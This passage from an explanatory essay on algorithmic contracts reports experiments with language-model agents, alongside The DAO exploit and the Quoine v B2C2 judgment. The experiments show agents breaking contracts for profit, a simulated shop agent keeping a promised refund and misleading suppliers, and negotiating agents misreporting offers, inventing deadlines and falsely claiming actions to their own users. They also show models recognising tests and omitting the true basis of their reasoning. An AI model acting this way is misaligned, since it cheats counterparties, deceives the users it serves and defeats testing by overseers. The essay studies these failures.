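| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 29% |
| Contract-keeping program | 0% | 3% |

As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment. This sixth payment was due after the fifth and last delivery, so the caterer had no way to respond. While the caterer kept its side of the contract, the model made about 83% of its payments correctly, or almost exactly five out of six.

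Caterers broke their contracts for more varied reasons. In one example, Claude Opus 5 delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of the ingredients, and then stopped. In what they call a preliminary analysis, Sajja and Zimmermann used a language model to help classify the agents' written reasoning, and judged 94% of the customers' breaches deliberate but only 56% of the caterers'. Many of the other caterers may have planned badly and run out of ingredients. But difficulty doesn't explain the overall pattern, because the models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones.

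Breaking the contract sometimes improved an agent's results. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 6% higher as a customer than the program that kept its contracts, and Claude Opus 5 earned $54 as a caterer, compared with $49 for the program. Gemini 3.6 Flash earned only $41, so its deployer would have been better off with an honest and more competent agent. In every case, the counterparty lost money or food it was entitled to.

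Claude Opus 5 was the caterer most likely to break a contract with an honest customer, but it also lost the most when the customer never paid. It lost $19.60 on average in that case, out of a starting budget of $20 or $40, while GPT-5.6 Sol spent nothing on ingredients.

It is less clear whether the instructions invited the breaches. Caterers were told, "Aim to perform the contract in a way that maximizes your profit." An employee given that instruction would usually understand that the firm still intends to pay its bills. But it could also be read as permission to leave bills unpaid when that raises profit, and the game had no courts and no reputation or future business to lose. The experiment shows what these models do when a deployer asks for profit and specifies nothing else, as many deployers probably would.

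Breach rates fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%, when Sajja and Zimmermann added a little guidance to the agents' instructions. In one version, they told the agents to avoid being the first to violate the contract. In another, they warned that an agent that violated the contract might lose future contracts with the same partner. The agents then earned less, and as caterers they did substantially worse than the contract-keeping program, so much of their earlier success had come from breaking contracts.

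These models are among the newest in the experiments described here, although all three companies have since released newer ones. The results were similar when the scenario involved hotel cleaning or computer services instead of catering. But the counterparties were simple programs, and two language models might treat each other better or worse.

### Contracts that software enforces

A promise is easier to rely on if software carries it out. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested whether contracts enforced this way help agents cooperate. In their game, two players cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. Players get 20 points for reaching the far corner, plus 5 for each chip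 they have left, but nothing if they don't reach it.

In the main version, players could promise to pay for each other's future steps, but nothing enforced these promises. Six models played against copies of themselves, and on average they failed to honour 32% of their promises.

| Model | Promises not honoured |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% |
| Llama Maverick | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% |
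| Llama Scout | 53% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% |

These figures overstate deliberate cheating because they include players who had run out of the right chips. Each player's task was to maximise its own score, so players had a reason to break any promise that meant giving up a chip for nothing in return. But cheating also harmed the players who did it, because two players who cannot trust each other may both fail to reach the corner.

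Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. In one version, another language model turned the conversation into a short list of squares, stating who would supply chips for whom. Once both players approved the list, the software moved the chips automatically, and a player who couldn't supply a promised chip scored zero immediately. Such an agreement is both an algorithmic contract and a smart contract.

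The players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79% of the time with these contracts and 61% without them.

Contracts in ordinary language made things worse on those boards. The software saved the whole negotiation, and before each move a language model read it to decide whether the agreement covered that move. Both players finished only 46% of the time. The terms were about as generous as in the coded contracts, covering about 1.3 squares per player when each player needed help with two. With either kind of contract, the players had to make further deals during the game. After agreeing in ordinary language, they proposed fewer than half as many deals as they did with coded contracts, often explaining that the contract already covered their needs. Both deployers lost out even though neither player cheated.

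The coded contracts also changed how players of unequal strength shared the gains. On some boards, only one player could finish without help. The weaker player's average score rose by 68% with a coded contract, while the stronger player's barely changed, although it could have demanded a lot in return for its help. A third kind of contract let the players trade points instead of steps, and the results were often lopsided. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player received points from the other.

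Contracts in code suit a board with 16 squares because the players can list everything that might happen. The designers of The DAO mistakenly thought they had done the same. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that precise contracts may work less well when people cannot foresee every outcome. Their findings are also limited because they paired each model only with itself, played most boards once, and used models from 2025.

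### Shops with real customers

All of these negotiations were simulated. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put an agent in charge of a real shop. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's report, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent looked for suppliers, ordered stock, set prices and talked to customers through the office messaging system. Andon Labs staff filled the shelves.

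The shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into handing out discount codes and giving some goods away. When they asked for cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, it ordered some and sold them for less than it had paid. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

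The model was instructed to make a profit, so its mistakes did not come from its instructions. Apart from the invented account, the mistakes mostly harmed the deployer and pleased the customers, some of whom enjoyed seeing what they could get. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. The habits that make a good assistant can therefore produce bad contracts when the requests come from the other party to the deal.

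In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and better tools. The business improved, but the agent still had trouble recognising a contract it should refuse. An employee proposed that the shop agree immediately on a price for a large quantity of onions to be delivered in January. The agent responded enthusiastically until someone pointed out that US law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958.

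Andon Labs has also tested models in a simulated vending business that runs for a year. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, and had misled suppliers to get lower prices. Here the customer and suppliers bore the harm. Andon Labs had told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, which came close to asking for this behaviour.

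The contrast with the generous shopkeeper of 2025 does not establish that newer models bargain more ruthlessly, because the instructions had changed as well as the model, and the cheated customer and suppliers were simulated. In the catering experiment, the same three models broke far fewer contracts when given an extra sentence or two of guidance, which suggests that the instructions matter a great deal.

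## Why the creator does not know what the algorithm will do

Sajja and Zimmermann wrote every instruction that their catering agents received, but they had to run the experiment to find out that GPT-5.6 Sol would withhold the last payment. Knowing an algorithm can mean being able to read its code, predict its output for a particular input, describe its strategy (how it behaves in general), or explain an outcome afterwards. A firm may be able to do any one of these without being able to do the others.

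Anyone with a copy of a deterministic program can predict its output for a given input by running the copy first, without reading the code. Kirilenko and colleagues used trading records to describe the high-frequency traders' strategy, but they did not have the code and could not have predicted any individual order. In the Q-learning experiments, economists could look up what each program would charge in every situation, yet they disagreed for years about whether its strategy included punishment. The regulators explained much of the flash crash within five months, but no one can use their explanation to predict when the next one will happen.

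### The DAO as a test case

The DAO, the investment fund that Scholz treats as the clearest black box, shows how much these kinds of knowledge can differ. Investors bought voting tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on which projects the fund should pay for. *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on “The DAO”* (Mark, Zamfir and Sirer, 2016) reports that the fund had raised 11.5 million ether by 26 May 2016. Its code was public and deterministic.

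Investors who wanted their money back could not simply withdraw it. They had to split off into a "child" fund that ran the same code, and then wait for several weeks. Daian (2016), in *Analysis of the DAO exploit*, went through the function that carried out a split. In simplified form, it did the following:

1. Calculate the investor's share from their recorded balance.
2. Move that share to the child fund.
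3. Send any reward the fund owes to the investor's account.
4. Set the investor's balance to zero.

On Ethereum, the account that receives a payment can itself be a program, which runs when the payment arrives. The attacker's program responded to step 3 by starting another split. The fund had not yet reached step 4, so it calculated the same share and moved it again. An attacker with a share of $1,000 could move $30,000 by nesting 30 splits. *The DAO hack* (Junion, 2021) explains that the developers eventually fixed this by swapping two lines, so that the code updated the balance before paying out.

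| Kind of knowledge | What people knew about The DAO |
|---|---|
| Reading the code | Anyone with the skill could read all of it before investing |
| Predicting an output | Anyone who ran a copy against the attacker's program would have seen the drain, but they had to think of trying such a program |
| Describing the strategy | Investors knew how the fund was meant to work, but that description left out repeated withdrawals |
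| Explaining the outcome | Daian published a line-by-line explanation the day after the attack |

The attacker took about 3.6 million ether on 17 June. Estimates of the loss range from $50 million to $60 million, probably because the price of ether was falling. Gerard's *The DAO* reports that the price fell from $21.50 to $15, which would cut the value of the stolen ether from about $78 million to $55 million.

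Some people had foreseen the flaw. Sirer (2026), in *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, recalls that his colleague Andrew Miller had warned about this type of fault in August 2014. Sirer also presents the call for a moratorium he co-wrote in May 2016 as a warning about weaknesses the attacker later exploited. But the 2016 paper set out to analyse how the fund's rules encouraged investors to vote strategically, a different problem from the order of steps in a withdrawal.

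On 9 June a programmer gave a more specific warning, showing that repeated withdrawals could empty many Ethereum contracts. On 12 June Slock.it, the company that had written The DAO, announced that none of The DAO's funds were at risk. Daian found that the developers had already corrected the dangerous pattern in a planned update. But according to Gerard, any change to the running code took two weeks and needed the investors' agreement.

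Expert review had not been enough either. Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) reports that the designer of Solidity, the fund's programming language, had reviewed the code. It also says that the developers had never written a separate specification of what The DAO should do. A reviewer could therefore compare the code only with an informal idea of a fund that pays each investor once. In an open letter, someone claiming to be the attacker called the repeated payment a "feature", but the letter's signature was invalid.

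Reading a program may not reveal what it will do, even when the reader knows exactly what to look for. After the attack, Ethereum's developers considered blocking every transaction that would move the drained ether. But the only general way to find out whether a program will do that is to run it. Gerard explains that an attacker could have exploited this by flooding the network with long computations that touched the drained ether only at the end.

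Scholz moves straight from organisations like The DAO to "self-teaching" algorithms. But The DAO was not self-teaching, and it still depended on people to vote, as Dhanoa (2021) notes in *Making Mistakes with Machines*. By Scholz's own test, which is whether people can decipher an algorithm's logic, The DAO was a clear box, even if it was a black box to most of its roughly 11,000 investors, who presumably could not read Solidity.

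The correction weakens her argument more than a wrong label would, because she expects firms to be able to anticipate what a clear box will do. The DAO's creators could read everything and had both a warning and a correction, but they were still wrong about whether the money was safe.

### Secrecy, skill and scale

The sociologist Jenna Burrell described three sources of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016). A company may keep its algorithm secret, or readers may lack the skill to understand it. A learned model may also work in a way that does not match human reasoning, so that it is opaque even to a skilled person with full access to it.

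Disclosure ends secrecy, and an investor who cannot read code can hire someone who can. Neither remedy helps much with a large learned model. A pricing model that uses 1,000 details about a customer has nearly 500,000 pairs of details that might affect the price in combination, not counting groups of three or more. Someone could see every number in the model and still be unable to explain why one traveller's fare is $300.

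Most of The DAO's investors lacked the skill to read its code. Trading firms in 2010 kept their programs secret from each other. The Q-learning programs had Burrell's third problem on a small scale, because economists could read every cell of the programs' tables but could not tell from them what strategy the programs were following.

Burrell wrote about systems that classify things, such as spam filters, and her categories explain why people have trouble understanding a single model. They do not cover the two Amazon booksellers, whose rules were each easy to understand and caused trouble only together.

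### Rivals that are also learning

An algorithm's output depends on its input, and in many markets other firms' algorithms supply that input. If those algorithms are learning too, the group's behaviour may never stabilise.

In *Complex Dynamics in Learning Complicated Games* (2013), Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer simulated games between two players who each had 50 possible moves, with payoffs generated at random. After each round, the players shifted towards the moves that would have earned them more. When one player's gains tended to be the other's losses and both had long memories, their behaviour was often chaotic. It kept changing without repeating, even though the learning rules were deterministic.

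In a chaotic system, small differences grow quickly. If a forecaster's error doubles every round, an initial error of one part in a million becomes as large as the quantity itself after 20 rounds. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only three or four rounds. Even with a perfect copy of both programs, a creator would need impossibly precise knowledge of their current state to predict their moves far ahead.

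Other games in the study settled. When the players had long memories and their interests were better aligned, there were often many stable outcomes, and the starting point determined which one the players reached. The Q-learning sellers resemble this case more than the chaotic one, since both sellers can profit from high prices and different sessions ended with different tables. Financial trading is probably closer to the chaotic case, because one trader's gain is often another's loss. In later work with James Sanders, Galla and Farmer found that chaos becomes more common as the number of players grows.

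The study cannot show which real markets are chaotic, because their payoffs are not random. Some kinds of forecast are also still possible in a chaotic system. Meteorologists cannot predict the weather on a particular day next year, but they know that January will probably be colder than July. A firm might similarly know how often its prices will exceed a certain level without knowing when.

### How much testing can rule out

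A firm that cannot predict its algorithm can test it many times and count the bad contracts. If each contract has a probability *p* of being bad, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To be 95% confident, the firm looks for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so when *p* is small, that value is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

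| Clean tests | Highest failure rate the tests leave open | Bad contracts per day at that rate, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

The true rate may be much lower, or zero. But a firm that has run 300,000 tests without a failure and makes a million contracts a day cannot rule out ten bad ones daily. If one of the tests fails, the upper limit on the rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the firm needs roughly 474,000 tests in total to bring the limit back to 1 in 100,000.

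The number of tests a firm needs depends on the largest loss a single contract can cause. Ten bad contracts a day may be acceptable to a shop that loses a few hundred dollars by selling ten pairs of shoes too cheaply, but a fund can lose a third of its money through one faulty withdrawal.

Somebody also has to recognise the bad contracts. A person who spends one minute on each contract would take 5,000 hours to check 300,000. A firm can use a language model instead, as several of the negotiation experiments did, but if the model misses half of the bad contracts, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

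The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the contracts the firm will make. Zillow's forecasts faced a different housing market from the one in its records. Competitors may change their software after the tests end, and counterparties may look for the rare input that causes a failure. Random testing of The DAO might have gone on for years without producing a program that restarted a withdrawal before it finished. The attacker needed to find only one such program and could use it as often as the code allowed.

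As the fund grew, attackers also had more to gain from searching for a flaw. Christoph Jentzsch, its lead developer, had expected it to raise only $5 million, according to Junion. It came to hold $150 million.

### Agents behave differently when their user is present

Even a small difference between the test and actual use can matter. Most negotiation experiments give an agent written instructions and no further input, as Zhu and colleagues did with their buyers and sellers. Real customers may answer the agent's questions during the negotiation and want to approve the deal.

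Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared the two arrangements in seven bargaining games, including selling a car and dividing a pool of objects. They ran each game 100 times with each of eight models under each arrangement, 11,200 runs in all. Without a user present, both agents found their users' preferences in their instructions. With a user present, one agent had to ask for those preferences in a private conversation. It could consult the user again during the negotiation and needed the user's consent to close the deal. The user, played by another language model (GPT-5.6 Terra), could not see what the two agents wrote to each other.

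Agents with a user got payouts 13.7% higher on average than agents without one. They made 5.0 offers per negotiation, compared with 2.9, and usually conceded in smaller steps. The gain in payout was 36% in a simple game about the price of a single item and 26% in one about splitting $100, but only 1.4% in the sale of a used car and close to zero in the two games where the agents divided several kinds of goods.

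Agents with a user also presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand more often, in 17.4% of negotiations, up from 2.9%. One user called a price a strong target and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent told the counterparty that the price was "non-negotiable". Misconduct towards the counterparty, such as misstating an earlier offer or threatening to turn to buyers who did not exist, rose from 2.6% to 5.5%.

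In 14.3% of negotiations, the agent misled or unfairly pressured its own user. It might misreport a counterparty's offer, claim to have sent a counteroffer it had not sent, or invent a deadline. The rate was zero in negotiations without a user, but only because there was no user to mislead.

Pan and colleagues then reduced the user's role to see what caused the changes.

| The user's part in the negotiation | Change in payout | Negotiations in which the agent misled or pressed its user |
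|---|---|---|
| None | – | Not possible |
| Only neutral replies, such as "I'll leave it to you" | −0.3% | 8.6% |
| A full conversation at the start, then neutral replies | +7.0% | 8.8% |
| Full participation | +13.7% | 14.3% |

The better payouts depended on what the user told the agent, but much of the misconduct appeared even when the user contributed nothing. One agent told a neutral user that it would make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system" for closing the deal. Misconduct had almost no correlation with an agent's payout. Longer negotiations explained about a third of the increase in misconduct towards counterparties.

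It is less certain that the user's presence itself caused the changes. When no user was present, the agent's instructions included the user's preferences, but when one was present, the agent had to ask for them. A neutral user would tell it little or nothing, so some of the errors may come from missing information. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain the changes and that real people may affect agents differently from simulated ones.

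Models also differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressed its user in half of its negotiations, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 1.6%. Terra also played the user, and another model from its family judged the transcripts, so the setup may have favoured Terra. In about 700 negotiations with a user, Terra never falsely claimed to have taken an action. By the rule of three, its true rate could still be about 0.4%, or more than 4,000 false claims in a million negotiations.

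A firm that had tested these agents with written instructions alone would have measured the 2.6% but learned nothing about how the agents treat their own users. The rates at which agents exceeded their budgets or broke their contracts in earlier experiments could also be higher or lower when a customer takes part.

### Looking inside a model and asking it for reasons

Interpretability researchers try to work out which computations inside a model produce its output. Their work is the most direct answer to Burrell's third kind of opacity, and it has made some progress. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled short requests. They built a more readable approximation of the model, mapped which internal features influenced which others, and checked the map by suppressing features and seeing whether the answer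 changed.

When the model added 36 and 59, for example, one path approximated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school. That is a correct way to add, but it is not what the researchers had found inside the model.

The researchers obtained a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the requests they tried. A request of a few dozen words could take hours to analyze, and a negotiation can run to thousands of words. With current methods of this kind, a firm might partly explain one surprising contract afterwards, but it could not check a million contracts a day. Many firms cannot use these methods at all, because they rent a model that returns text and gives them no access to its internal numbers.

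Interpretability may be more useful for checking whether a test result means what it seems to mean. Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described internal features linked to recognising tests. When researchers suppressed these features, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. A record with no failures can therefore depend partly on the model recognising the test, which violates the assumption behind the rule of three.

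It is much easier to ask an agent why it agreed to a price, or to read the reasoning it writes before acting. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether such reasoning is complete. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Similarly, an agent whose price depends on a customer's postcode might write only about costs and demand.

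Newer models may give more complete reasons, but a deployer cannot tell from the text alone whether they do. Fish and colleagues used a better check in their pricing experiment. They replaced sentences in an agent's notes and measured whether the price changed. Forcing a Q-learning program to cut its price is a similar check. Both methods test what influences the program without relying on its own account.

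An agent's report of what happened is easier to verify than its reasons. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, agents misreported the negotiation to their users in about 13% of cases. Anyone with the messages between the two agents could have found these errors, but the users did not have the messages, and a customer who uses an agent to save time may not want to read them.

### Vendors, deployers and the incentive not to look

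Several companies may each hold part of the knowledge needed to foresee a bad contract. A firm that sells pricing software knows how its model works and what data it learned from. The hotel that uses the software knows that a music festival is coming, that half its rooms are under repair and that a rival has just closed. If the software responds badly to this combination, neither company will have foreseen it, because the vendor was unaware of the hotel's circumstances and the hotel didn't know the software had this weakness.

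Dhanoa notes that a programmer who writes software for general sale may have no idea who will use it or what the people on the other side of the contract will believe. The buyer may know little about the code but a great deal about why it chose that product, perhaps because the product exploits a common mistake. Looking only at the programmer's knowledge would miss the buyer's reason. Dhanoa compares a programmer who works for one client to a lawyer who drafts a contract, since the client's instructions also help determine what the program does.

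Language-model agents can divide the knowledge among more companies. One trains the model, another writes the instructions and connects the payment system, and a shop uses the result. A vendor may also have information that none of its customers can see. For example, if two neighbouring petrol stations use the same vendor, it could notice that both stations' margins have risen, while each station sees only its own.

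Firms do not always want to close these gaps. Suppose an audit costs $100,000 and has a one in ten chance of finding a fault that overcharges customers by $5 million a year. The audit is worth $500,000 to customers on average. But the firm would pay for it and might lose $5 million of income, so it has little financial reason to look unless it expects the overcharging to lead to refunds or lost customers.

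If the law punishes only firms that knew what their software was doing, it can discourage them from finding out, because an audit creates evidence of knowledge. Scholz argued that companies would not monitor their black boxes adequately as long as the law treated algorithms as mere tools. Her argument was a legal one, and she did not measure how much companies monitored their algorithms.

Firms have a stronger reason to look for faults when those faults cost them their own money. After investors in The DAO saw a third of the fund disappear, audits of Ethereum contracts became standard practice and companies formed to do them, according to Sirer. But Junion noted in 2021 that attackers were still taking more than $50 million at a time from Ethereum projects, including some that professional firms had audited.

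## The trades at 250 times the market price in Quoine v B2C2

Late on 19 April 2017, the trading firm B2C2's software sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), the trial judgment of the Singapore International Commercial Court, gives the dollar rates that the software used in its safety checks. At those rates, the ether was worth about $15,500 and the bitcoin about $3.7 million. Nobody was monitoring the trades as they happened, and the exchange, Quoine, reversed them the next day. B2C2 sued, and the Singapore courts had to decide what a firm knows when a program makes its contracts.

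### Six days without prices

Quoine ran a platform on which customers traded cryptocurrencies. It was also the platform's main market maker, a trader that continually offers both to buy and to sell so that others have someone to trade with. Its chief technology officer, Mario Gomez Lozada, estimated that Quoine did about 98% of the market making. A program called the Quoter fetched prices from four other exchanges and used them to create orders.

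On 13 April Quoine changed the login passwords for several critical systems but forgot to update the Quoter to match. The Quoter could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert for that kind of failure was off, so nobody at Quoine noticed. The old orders remained on the platform, and customers used them up over the next six days.

This shortage became dangerous because some customers traded with borrowed funds. The firm Pulsar and the trader Yu Tomita had borrowed ether from Quoine and would have to buy ether to repay it. As the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) explains, the platform constantly estimated what repayment would cost by simulating the purchase against the orders then available.

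Suppose a customer owes 100 ether. If sellers offer all 100 at the usual 0.04 bitcoin each, repayment costs 4 bitcoin. If they offer only 20 at that price and the next seller wants 1 bitcoin each for the other 80, repayment costs 0.8 + 80 = 80.8 bitcoin. The customer then looks unable to repay, although ether still costs 0.04 bitcoin everywhere else.

At 11:31 p.m. GMT the platform flagged Pulsar's collateral as too low and began buying ether on Pulsar's behalf at the best price available. It did the same for Tomita at 11:53. The purchases for Pulsar rose steadily in price.

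| Sellers | Bitcoin per ether |
|---|---|
| Mostly Quoine and Pulsar itself, from earlier orders | 0.039 to 0.042 |
| Other traders, and Pulsar again | 0.05 to 1 |
| B2C2, from 11:52 p.m. | 9.99999 and 10 |

Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the platform took more than 3,000 because it did not check whether customers could pay. Lozada admitted in court that this was poor design, but hesitated to call it a bug, since the system had matched the orders as designed. The day after the trades, with Pulsar's strenuous encouragement, he cancelled the ones with B2C2, even though a filled order was "irreversible" under Quoine's own terms.

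The trial judge counted seven trades, as did SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* (2019), while the Singapore Court of Appeal counted 13. Both courts give the same totals of bitcoin and ether, so they mean the same transactions. Perhaps B2C2's software placed seven orders and the platform filled them in 13 parts. B2C2's programmer spoke in court of "seven little orders", which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

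### A price for an empty market

Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's founders, wrote almost all of its trading software. To set a price, the software read the 20 best orders on the platform, ignored the very small ones, and made a series of adjustments. It needed some prices to start from, and Boonen didn't want it to stop working whenever the market was empty, so he had it always add fallback prices to its internal copy of the order list. The fallback price for selling ether was 10 bitcoin per ether. Ordinarily nobody would accept that price, because better offers were available.

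Boonen first set the fallback price close to infinity, then at the equivalent of about 50 bitcoin per ether, and in June 2016 he lowered it to 10. Quoine's expert thought he lowered it to make a trade at that price more likely. Boonen agreed that he wanted a price the platform would not reject. But he said, and the trial judge believed him, that the earlier figure had applied to every pair of currencies and that the new one also protected B2C2 if the market moved violently or another part of its software failed.

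The expert also noticed that the software treated buying and selling differently. It had a fallback price of 0.00001 bitcoin for buying ether, but in his simulation the resulting order was worth only $2.43, and the software dropped orders under $20. When selling, it limited the amount of ether by its usual dollar value and ignored the price in the order. This protected B2C2 from selling too much ether but didn't limit the bitcoin it could receive. A limit on the bitcoin would have protected only the buyer.

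B2C2's fallback price resembles the stub quotes of the flash crash. Quoine's expert made the same comparison and called the practice market manipulation. The trial judge excluded that evidence because it came too late and went beyond the questions he had approved for the experts.

### Whose knowledge counts

People are generally bound by what they appear to agree to, even if they have made a mistake. The doctrine of unilateral mistake makes an exception when the other side knew about the mistake. In one Singapore case, an employee of an online shop accidentally changed the price of a laser printer from S$3,854 to S$66. By the next morning, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. Some of the buyers sued for their printers and lost because they had known the price was an error.

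Singapore law has two versions of the doctrine of unilateral mistake. At common law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. Under equity, a more flexible set of rules that judges developed alongside the common law, a court can also grant relief when the other side merely ought to have known, but only if that side behaved unconscionably.

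In the printer case, the buyers had seen the price before they ordered, but nobody at B2C2 knew that it was making a contract. B2C2 argued that only knowledge at the moment of contracting counts, which would have won it the case. The legal scholars Low and Mik, whose commentary the Singapore Court of Appeal quoted, objected that this would make anyone who contracts through software immune from the doctrine, however glaring the other side's mistake.

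Quoine instead asked the court to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor that night. It also cited Scholz's article to support treating algorithms as the legal agents of the people who use them. On that basis, it argued that the court should consider what the programmer knew when he wrote the software.

The trial judge, Simon Thorley, refused to imagine a meeting, since both sides had chosen to trade without people. He also declined to define the legal relationship between a program and the person behind it. But he accepted Quoine's argument that the programmer's knowledge was what mattered. He reasoned that when a cook uses a kitchen blender, the relevant intention is the cook's at the time of blending. With trading software, it is the programmer's, because the programmer decided in advance how the software would work. Quoine still lost the case, because Thorley found that Boonen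 had not known of any mistake.

### What the programmer knew

The appeal judges upheld Quoine's liability for breach of contract by four to one in February 2020. The majority included the chief justice of Singapore and a former chief justice of Australia (Fountain Court Chambers, *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal*, 2020). They asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that the offer "would only ever be accepted by a party operating under a mistake". Their test also required the programmer to have been acting to take advantage of that mistake.

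WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that Thorley, the trial judge, considered what the programmer knew when writing the software, while the majority on appeal also included everything that the programmer, or whoever was running the program, learned before the contract was formed. If Boonen had noticed on 18 April that the market was emptying and left the software running to profit from it, his knowledge would have counted.

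There was no evidence that he had noticed. B2C2 traded on 15 exchanges, and he did not check this small market every day. When he wrote the software, he knew that the market might become empty and that his fallback price might then reach the platform. He thought a trade at that price was unlikely, gave little thought to how one might happen, and never considered forced purchases. Thorley called his programming "opportunistic" but "in no respect sinister", and the majority saw no reason to disagree.

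The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its own terms by reversing them. Thorley had refused to order Quoine to return the bitcoin itself, because its price had risen so much that returning it would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. He left the amount of compensation to a later hearing.

Another reason the majority gave for rejecting the common-law claim was that the traders were not mistaken about a term of the contract, because the programs had arrived at the price exactly as designed. The traders' mistake was to assume that the platform would work properly. The judges relied on an English case from 1871 in which a racehorse trainer refused a delivery of new oats because he had wanted old ones. A buyer who wrongly believes that the oats are old is bound even if the seller knows he believes this, unless the seller has promised old oats or knows that the buyer thinks old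 oats were promised.

This part of the ruling may matter more than the test of knowledge for algorithmic contracts. If the price a working program sets is always the price its deployer agreed to, the deployer can hardly ever be mistaken about it, however absurd it is. The majority considered Boonen's knowledge partly because they had not decided whether equity covers a wider range of mistakes.

The words "only ever" also make their test very strict. Read literally, it protects a programmer who believes that 99 out of 100 people who accept a certain price will do so by mistake, and the other because the market has really changed. Elsewhere the majority used a looser version, which requires only that the programmer should have expected that a mistake might arise, and designed the algorithm to exploit it. The difference did not affect Boonen, who had not set out to exploit anybody, but it could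 decide a case about a programmer who had.

Critics of the trial judgment had already objected to looking at the programmer's knowledge. Nik Yeo and Joseph Farmer pointed out that the traders' mistake occurred after the programmer had finished work, so he could hardly have known of it. Low and Mik compared such a programmer to Nostradamus. The majority replied that the programmer need only foresee the type of mistake, not the particular one.

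They did not apply this consistently. In rejecting Quoine's case, they said that Boonen would have had to foresee a "perfect storm" that began with the problems in the Quoter, which is a particular mistake. If they had asked about the type of mistake, the question would have been whether he should have realised that anyone paying 10 bitcoin for an ether was almost certainly acting on an error, and the answer to that is much less clear. Quoine would still have had to show that he meant to take advantage of such an error.

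### What anyone would have seen

Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He agreed with the majority about the common law but would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades in equity. His test was whether a reasonable trader who knew what was happening would have had to conclude that the trades resulted from a fundamental error, so it did not matter that nobody was awake to see them.

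Lord Mance found the answer in an email that B2C2 sent to Quoine at 6:15 the next morning, with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Boonen had testified that he first suspected an error and then thought something incredible had happened in the market. Lord Mance doubted that Boonen could have believed the market explanation for more than a second, because B2C2's connections to other exchanges would have shown that it was wrong.

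The majority drew the opposite conclusion from the same email. They reasoned that it was sent after the contracts were made, so it did not show what Boonen knew at the time, and that a man who had set a trap would not have reacted that way. Both readings are reasonable, because the email is good evidence that Boonen had not planned the trades and that their price looked like an error to the first person who saw it. The judges disagreed about which of these facts should matter.

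The majority considered it wrong to give the parties a last look at contracts they had agreed to make without one. Quoine could have reserved the right to cancel, and had tried to do so four weeks before the trades, when it posted a risk statement on its website mentioning that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value". Both courts held that this never became part of the contract, because Quoine had not properly told its customers about the change. A fixed cut-off like the one US exchanges applied after the flash crash would have cancelled the trades.

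Lord Mance answered that judges developed the law of mistake for problems that the parties could have covered in their contract but did not. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them do not accept every result of an obvious malfunction. He also did not think that Quoine's carelessness should decide the matter, because the same trades could have occurred, and been just as unjust, if a mouse had eaten through the cable between the platform and the Quoter.

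His test works less well when the error is smaller. Some of the forced purchases that night were at 1 bitcoin per ether, 25 times the usual price, and others were at 0.05 or 0.07. A reasonable trader would probably recognise the price of 1 bitcoin as an error but might not recognise the others, so neither side could be sure which trades would stand until a court decided.

Reversal can also harm people who relied on a trade. Before Quoine acted, B2C2's software had resold slightly under a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Lord Mance preferred equity partly because it allows a court to leave a contract in place when undoing it would hurt an innocent third party. B2C2 had not argued that its resales should prevent the reversal.

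### When the programmer never considered the price

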